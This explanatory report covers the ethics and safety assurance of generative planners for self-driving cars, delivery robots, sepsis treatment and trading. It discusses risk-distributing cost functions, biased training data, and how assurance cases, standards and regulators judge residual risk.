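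Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner's car bore about as much risk as the selfish planner's, while other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. However, the simulated accidents did similar total harm to other road users under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The accidents are still the better evidence, because the risk comparison uses the same estimates that the planner minimizes.

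The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the tests left out responsibility. Geisslinger and colleagues didn't propose final weights or a value for $R_{\max}$. They think both should come from a social consensus.

### When the principles disagree

Suppose the car can choose between two paths, A and B, that put different risks on its passenger and a cyclist.

| | Path A | Path B | Better path |
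|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.008 | 0.005 | B |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.001 | 0.005 | A |
| Total risk | 0.009 | 0.010 | A |
| Risk to the worst-off person | 0.008 | 0.005 | B |
| Difference between the two | 0.007 | 0 | B |

Minimizing total risk means choosing A, while minimizing the worst-off person's risk means choosing B. Better sensors wouldn't resolve this conflict, because it remains even when every number is exact. The guidelines also conflict. The German commission's rule 5 favours A, which puts the least risk on the cyclist. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the EU group on driverless vehicles wants vulnerable road users to have protection similar to that of others, which favours B.

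With only the average and equality terms, the planner picks A if $w_B$ is more than 14 times $w_E$, and otherwise picks B. Setting the maximum acceptable risk, $R_{\max}$, to 0.006 excludes A whatever the weights.

The planner's $J_M$ is meant to protect the worst-off, but it may not help here. It depends on harm instead of risk, so if the worst possible collision is equally harmful on both paths, $J_M$ is the same for both. It is also on a different scale from average risk. With equal weights and $\gamma = 1$, reducing the greatest harm from 0.80 to 0.78 would justify raising the average risk from 0.005 to 0.020. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the term, so the choice of $\gamma$ partly determines whom the car protects, although it looks like a technical setting.

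Some people object to adding up risks at all. The German commission's rule 9 prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although the commission accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the commission contrasts this with shooting down a hijacked airliner, which Germany's constitutional court has forbidden. The people in the airliner are identifiable, whereas the programmer doesn't know who the victims will be. That is true when a developer sets the weights, but by the time the car chooses between A and B, its cameras can detect the cyclist. In ordinary driving, though, the car distributes small risks rather than selecting someone to die, so the objection is weaker there than in a dilemma.

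Later work has done more to change the risk estimates than to settle the weights. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) improves the prediction of other road users' movements. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trains a driving policy with a similar cost function and compares it with a selfish version. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that planners calculate everyone's risk from the car's point of view. The planner has the car's intended path, but a cyclist has to guess it, so a manoeuvre that the planner rates as safe can look dangerous to the cyclist. A planner that takes other road users' perspectives drives more cautiously when the car's intentions are hard to predict. This matters for a generative planner because its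 successive plans may pass a cyclist on different sides, which makes the car's path harder to guess.

The ethicists Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo responded to the original planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico* that, in a later book, they hold that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save. The German commission was more sceptical, stating in its rule 8 that a choice between one life and another can't be standardized. A public vote on the weights would give them legitimacy, but it wouldn't show that the risk estimates are right.

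### Using the cost with a generative planner

Geisslinger and colleagues note that other methods could generate the paths in step 1, so a generative planner could supply a batch of plans that the cost would then rank. The cost could also steer the sampler through guidance if a smooth approximation replaced the maximum and the absolute differences. When the cost is used for ranking, $R_{\max}$ can still exclude finished plans.

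Filtering or ranking plans by estimated risk favours those whose risk the model underestimates, just as choosing by a critic's score favours plans the critic overrates. Suppose every plan has a true risk of 0.005, the limit $R_{\max}$ is 0.003, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.001. A single plan would wrongly pass 2.3% of the time. In a batch of 100, at least one plan would wrongly pass 90% of the time, and such a plan would then be ranked first.

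Guidance can make this worse because it searches for plans with low estimated risk. If the prediction network has learned only from cars that gave cyclists plenty of room, it may not predict that a cyclist will swerve when a car comes close. Strong guidance could then push plans towards the cyclist to save time, without raising the estimated risk.

A developer can limit the damage by using a second risk model, trained on different data, to check only the chosen plan. If its errors were the same size as the first model's and independent of them, it would wrongly pass that plan 2.3% of the time. If both models learned from the same cautious drivers, the second check would help much less.

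### What the demonstrations teach

Even with a well-chosen objective, a planner can learn to break rules from its data. Surveys by Britain's Department for Transport regularly find that more than 40% of cars exceed the limit on free-flowing 30-mph roads. If 40% of the plans a planner samples for such roads involve speeding, eight independent samples have a 98% chance of including at least one speeding plan, and a critic that rewards progress will tend to select it. A speed limit is easy to add as a constraint, but deleting every recording in which a driver broke a rule would be a mistake, because the planner would also lose examples of drivers crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down van.

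Biased care is harder to see. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and skin colour affects the reading. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared readings with blood samples taken at nearly the same time. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. Gottlieb and colleagues (2022) found a corresponding difference in treatment in MIMIC-IV, the database medDreamer learned from, where Asian, Black and Hispanic patients received less extra oxygen than white patients with the same blood oxygen level.

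Suppose two patients both have a true oxygen saturation of 87%, but the oximeter shows 88% for one and 94% for the other. A planner trained on such records would raise the first patient's oxygen in most sampled plans and the second patient's in hardly any. The second patient's forecast readings would stay above 92%, so the plans would satisfy the oxygen limit that Yan and colleagues set for their sepsis policy. Removing race from the inputs wouldn't help, because the error is in the reading. The planner would also pass a fairness test that compared patients with equal readings, because it treats those patients equally. To find the problem, an assessor has to compare patients whose blood samples show the same oxygen saturation.

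In finance, the most profitable demonstrations in a planner's training data may be illegal. One such practice is spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. To buy cheaply, a trader displays large sell orders, buys when the price dips, and cancels the sell orders. Between 2008 and 2016, traders at JPMorgan placed hundreds of thousands of such orders for metals and US Treasury futures, and in 2020 the bank agreed to pay $920 million. A planner trained on those traders' records could learn to spoof, and choosing plans by profit would favour spoofing.

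American law defines spoofing by the trader's intention to cancel, which a sampler doesn't have, so a test has to measure something else. It could measure, for example, how often the system cancels large orders within a second of a trade on the other side of the market. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders when prices move, so a strict threshold would flag many of them, while a loose one would miss careful manipulation. The test can select cases for a compliance officer to examine, but it can't determine whether they are manipulation.

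### Demands that no trajectory test can settle

Even if these tests are sound, some of the most important ethical demands arguably concern the institution using the planner. Suppose two septic patients receive identical doses and respond identically, but only one was asked about the use of the planner and agreed to it. Their executed trajectories are the same, so any test that examines only the trajectory must give both the same result.

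An engineer can add a row for consent to the table and require that no planned dose start before consent is on record. This check catches missing forms but not invalid consent. Under the WHO guidance, consent must be informed, and patients must not be denied essential care for refusing. An auditor could interview patients about what they understood and check how the hospital treated those who refused. Many patients in septic shock can't consent at all, so the hospital also needs a rule for emergencies.

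Accountability can be partly checked from records. The German commission's rule 16 requires that it always be clear whether the person or the system is in control, and recommends logging who is responsible. An inspector can check such a log for gaps. Rule 10 also moves accountability from drivers to manufacturers, operators and public bodies, and the WHO guidance calls for prompt compensation when an algorithm contributes to harm. To find out whether an injured person can get compensation in practice, the inspector would also need to examine contracts, insurance and past claims.

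Under the MAS principles, people affected by a decision can request an explanation of which data the firm used and how the data affected the result. If a generative planner allocates a client's savings, the firm could rerun the decision with the same random seed and change only the client's age. If the share in equities falls from 60% to 40%, age had an effect in that run. The effect might be smaller with another seed, so the firm should report it across a batch of runs with different seeds.

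*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes evaluating trajectories against human reasons, but a trajectory can fit someone's reasons without being explained to them. Random sampling can also give two clients with identical data different portfolios, with the seed as the only explanation. This may be as acceptable as a lottery if both portfolios are equally good, but if one is clearly worse, the client who got it has a legitimate complaint, even though the planner didn't systematically disadvantage any group.

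The sceptic is therefore right that trajectory tests can't establish consent, accountability or adequate reasons. Checking these requires audits, interviews and documents, which a regulator can demand. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI* (2022), a consortium of 27 industry members has turned the Singapore principles into a checklist and a method for assessing fairness. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists guidelines that Singapore's regulator, MAS, issued on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and, unlike the American guidance for banks, include generative AI. The requirements for oversight and risk management apply from October 2027, and those for controls over a system's life cycle apply from October 2028.

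## How the evidence is combined into an assurance case

A regulator reviewing a generative planner may receive a mathematical proof, a thousand test results, a plan for human oversight and an audit of patients' consent. None of these shows by itself that the system is safe enough to use. An assurance case is a written argument that connects the evidence to that conclusion, so that others can check each step. When the conclusion is about safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case.

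*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes three basic parts of an assurance case. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings, such as "the brakes stop the robot within a metre". Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim. The argument breaks the top claim down into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. A good case also lists its assumptions, which the argument needs but doesn't establish, and its doubts, which are specific reasons a step may be wrong.

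### A case for a delivery robot

A hypothetical robot carries parcels along the pavements of one town at up to 1.5 m/s. Ten times a second, a diffusion planner proposes a path and a separate checker approves or rejects it. After a rejection, a fallback controller brakes at 2 m/s². The checker allows for a person walking straight towards the robot at 1.5 m/s. Between one check and a complete stop, the robot would cover 0.7 metres and the person 1.3 metres, so the checker has to locate everyone within 2 metres.

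The top claim is that the robot injures somebody at most once in 100,000 hours on approved pavements in dry, daylight conditions. Five smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| If the checker has located everyone within 2 metres, it approves only paths on which the robot can stop in time | Mathematical proof | Nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s |
| The fallback controller always brakes at 2 m/s² or more | 300 test stops | The pavement is like the test surfaces |
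| The checker overlooks at most one person in 1,000 | 3,000 staged encounters, none missed | The encounters are like real ones |
| The planner proposes a path that would hit somebody about once in 10 hours | 40 such paths in 400 hours of supervised driving | The streets and the planner stay the same |
| The robot runs only on approved pavements in dry daylight | Tests of its positioning system and its light and rain sensors | Conditions don't change faster than it can respond |

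If all five claims are true, the robot hits somebody only when the planner proposes a dangerous path and the checker has overlooked the person. The planner proposes a dangerous path once every 10 hours, and the checker overlooks the person in at most one case in 1,000, so there could be a collision as often as every 10,000 hours. If every collision causes an injury, that is ten times the permitted rate. Each piece of evidence looked adequate on its own, and the shortfall appeared only when they were combined.

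### How a reviewer would attack it

The multiplication is the weakest step, because a planner and a checker that use the same laser scanner can miss the same person. Suppose one dangerous path in 50 arises because the scanner missed somebody in dark clothing. The checker then misses that person too, and the robot hits somebody every 500 hours. The staged encounters wouldn't reveal this unless some volunteers wore dark clothes.

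A reviewer would therefore want to know who the volunteers were. If 20 upright adults each walked past the robot 150 times, the test shows little about a crouching child or a person in a wheelchair. A child on a scooter also breaks the assumption about walking speed.

A reviewer can also challenge the assurance case at the boundary of the operating conditions. If rain starts halfway through a delivery and wet leaves halve the robot's braking, the checker has to locate people 3.7 metres away instead of 2, and its proof no longer applies.

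A claim may also be missing. None of the five claims covers harm the robot causes by stopping. In 2019, the University of Pittsburgh paused a trial of delivery robots after a student who uses a wheelchair reported that one had blocked the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road. A robot can do this while its planner, checker and brakes all work as designed, so a case about the planner alone would not cover it. Bloomfield and Rushby call such events system failures and point out that they often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly.

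### Defence in depth

Engineers can examine the design of a conventional aircraft controller and become confident that it contains few faults. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for neural networks at present, because nobody understands their inner workings well enough. Testing alone can't make up for this when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Catastrophic failures in airliners must occur less than once in a billion hours, and it would take about 115,000 years to show this by testing one copy of a system.

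They therefore want the case to depend on learned components as little as possible. As in the Simplex architecture, simpler components guard the learned ones, but the design adds further layers in case a guard fails, which engineers call defence in depth. Some guards need no machine learning, such as a conventional navigation system that keeps a drone inside a permitted block of airspace whatever its planner proposes. The robot can be confined to approved pavements in the same way, though a position error of a few metres is enough to put it on the road.

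Locating people is harder. Conventional software could stop the robot for any solid object within 2 metres, but that would include every hedge and lamp post. Software that can distinguish a person from a lamp post normally uses machine learning, so it needs assurance too. In the Uber crash of 2018, the car's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never correctly predicted her path.

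A second, different perception system probably helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to test whether the two systems fail independently, so nobody can say by how much. For the robot, a bumper that cuts the motor on contact may be a better second safeguard than another camera, because it doesn't have to recognise anything. If the bumper prevented injury in nine out of ten collisions, the robot would just meet the target in the original calculation, but it would still miss the target in the version where both components fail to detect people in dark clothing.

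### What the standards require of a learned planner

Four methods and standards come up most often.

| Method or standard | Covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | A machine-learned component of an autonomous system | An argument with evidence at six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly vehicles | A safety case for the whole product, independent assessment, and measurements in use that test its claims |
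| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | A search for situations in which the vehicle is dangerous although nothing has broken, such as glare hiding an obstacle |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI component, control of its data throughout its life, and an argument that it meets the requirements |

AMLAS, from the University of York, would turn the robot's limit of "at most one dangerous path in 10 hours" into a requirement on the planner, then trace that requirement through the recordings, the training and the tests. The university's *Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence from every defined operating scenario, and for test data that the developer has kept apart from the training data. Two recordings of the same street a minute apart are almost copies, so both should go in the training data or both in the test data. For a generative planner, a tester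 also has to draw many plans for each scene.

The other standards cover more than the component. A team following ISO 21448 would ask how the planner behaves in a street market, even if every part works. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the experiments used to search for such situations are often massive but still incomplete. One objective set by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is that a system should tolerate inputs unlike those in its training. For the robot, that could mean stopping safely at the edge of the market.

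None of the four sets a maximum failure rate for a planner or specifies how many plans to sample. A developer can therefore follow all four and still have a weak case, so the reviewer has to judge whether the evidence is enough.

### Published cases and practitioners' experience

No published assurance case or certification appears to cover a generative planner. Waymo published its method for building safety cases in 2023, but not the full case for its cars. The closest academic work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the six stages of AMLAS to reinforcement learning and uses a small wheeled vehicle as its example. Davies and Sagoo (2025), in *Towards Verification of Learning-Based UAS Trajectory Generation in Uncertain Environments*, propose training a drone's path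 planner on gradually harder scenarios to make its behaviour easier to verify. They also note the lack of formal verification standards for drones and AI systems.

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including cars, defence, government and banking. Most of the discussion was about using generative AI to develop software, so it is only indirect evidence about planners. The researchers found many of the interviewees through their own contacts and chose them for variety, so the study can't show how common a view is.

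An architect of driver-assistance software, whose target is at most one failure in 100 million hours, said that the field lacks the tools and methods to build assurance cases for such systems. He plans to collect evidence across the next four or five software releases instead of relying on a single verification. A telecoms architect wanted separate AI systems to generate a product and its safeguards, because a single system might make the same mistake in both. A defence architect was willing to define success statistically, but said that his customers struggle to define what they would accept. A retail bank's policy required human involvement in every AI system.

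A consultant on underwater vehicles described a case in which engineers gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. In a test environment, the vehicle strayed off course after the third obstacle and had to be stopped with its kill switch.

### When the planner changes

A generative planner can change in less obvious ways.

| Change to the robot | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that survives |
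|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new recordings | Rate of dangerous paths, monitor thresholds | Checker's proof, brake tests |
| New guidance function, such as a reward for fast delivery | Rate of dangerous paths, monitor thresholds | Checker's proof, brake tests |
| 10 denoising rounds instead of 50 | Rate of dangerous paths, any proof about the sampler | Checker's proof, brake tests |
| New perception software in the checker | Staged encounters | Brake tests |
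| Twice the top speed | Nearly everything, since the checker must now locate people 5 metres away | Very little |

A new guidance function or fewer denoising rounds can change the distribution of plans without changing the network's weights, so a developer may not think of the result as a new planner. If a reward for fast delivery raises the rate of dangerous paths from one every 10 hours to one every hour, the expected number of injuries rises tenfold with the same checker. The checker reduces how much the safety case depends on the planner, but it would have to be perfect to remove that dependence entirely.

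### Releasing the system in stages

A developer can limit the damage from a mistake in the assurance case by starting with shadow operation, in which the new planner receives live data while the old one controls the robot. Running the checker on the new planner's proposals gives an early estimate of how often they are dangerous. This estimate covers only the situations that the old planner gets the robot into.

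The next step is a small fleet, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain how quickly it could grow. If a system has run for $n$ hours without a failure and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance of another $n$ hours without one is about even, and the chance of another $10n$ is only about one in 11. If engineers also have strong grounds for, say, 95% confidence that it contains no serious faults, they can expect about $10n$ more hours without a failure. On that basis, 2,000 hours without an injury would support a first year with ten robots working 2,000 hours each, and an injury-free first year would support a second with 100 robots.

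Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that nobody can have such confidence in a neural network, so for the robot that confidence would have to come from the guards. The calculation also assumes that the future will be like the past, and retraining can make that assumption false. Philip Koopman, who led the writing of UL 4600, has criticized staged release that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with him that early users face more risk than later ones, but consider this ethical if the initial risk is already tolerable.

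Serious injuries should be too rare to serve as a warning, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in a case still hold. The robot's case predicts one dangerous path in 10 hours. If the first ten robots log 25 dangerous paths in a combined 100 hours, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, and the developer can learn this before anyone is hurt.

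In medicine, the FDA can approve some changes in advance. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which, under the agency's guidance of December 2024, has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results each change must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for the sepsis planner might allow retraining every three months on new records, provided the dose limits and the kind of patient stay the same. Extending the planner to children would need a new application. The protocol would be hard to write because, although a test can show whether doses stay within their limits, off-policy estimates are too uncertain to show that survival hasn't fallen by a percentage point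 or two. Without a way to compare outcomes in patients, the FDA would have little reason to allow more than small changes.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk remains however good the case is, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. For cars, there is now an international framework for that decision. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver. They must also monitor it in use and report safety problems.

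The rules exist in two versions. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* says that one falls under a 1958 agreement, in which countries recognise one another's approvals. The other falls under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada and has no such recognition. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the 1998 version as a non-binding template. An official of the UN working group expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. Connected Automated Driving gives a date about five months earlier, but the 1958 agreement allows countries six months to object, which fits the January date better.

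Where the binding version applies, the manufacturer writes the safety case and a public authority decides whether to accept it. A 2022 EU regulation (EUR-Lex) already required manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document that their systems are free of unreasonable risk. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule covered automated driving, so company executives largely decide what risk is acceptable, subject to state permits and federal recalls. In its analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the UN text into its regulations. China plans a more detailed national rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

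Sidley also notes that the draft contained no numerical performance thresholds. Two authorities could therefore read the same safety case for a diffusion planner and reach different decisions. Official guidance should reduce such differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on the evidence manufacturers should provide. A revised version is due in September 2026.

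In medicine, the manufacturer judges whether the planner's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and a regulator or an independent body reviews that judgement. The hospital then decides whether to use the planner, and doctors and patients decide about individual treatments. England's health service has long required two safety cases for health software, one from the manufacturer and one from the organisation that deploys it. The hospital's case matters for a treatment planner because only the hospital knows how many doctors are on duty at night.

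In finance, the firm's management accepts the risk of loss, within limits that regulators impose. The American guidance on model risk leaves out generative models. No major financial regulator requires a safety case for a trading planner, although under Rule 15c3-5 a broker's chief executive must certify every year that the firm's controls on orders comply. Shareholders, clients and other traders bear much of the loss if the controls fail, but they do not sign the safety case, and neither do the pedestrians who bear much of the risk from a delivery robot.

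### Does writing the case create a bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. A team asked to show that a robot is safe will collect tests in which it stopped successfully and may never consider the wheelchair ramp.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was already complete. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and missed the one that probably caused the fire.

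Supporters of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that having the argument in writing at least let Haddon-Cave show where it went wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to challenge every step of a case, and they want the case to be strong enough to hold up when new information appears. They could add that dropping the argument wouldn't remove the bias, because a developer who fills in a checklist also believes that the robot is safe, and a checklist gives critics less to challenge.

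These replies work only if the critics are independent and have enough time. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer writes the case and will often have far more engineers than the authority reviewing it. An authority could pay a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe. It could also test its reviewers by planting known flaws in a practice case, much as a hospital can test its doctors by planting wrong doses.
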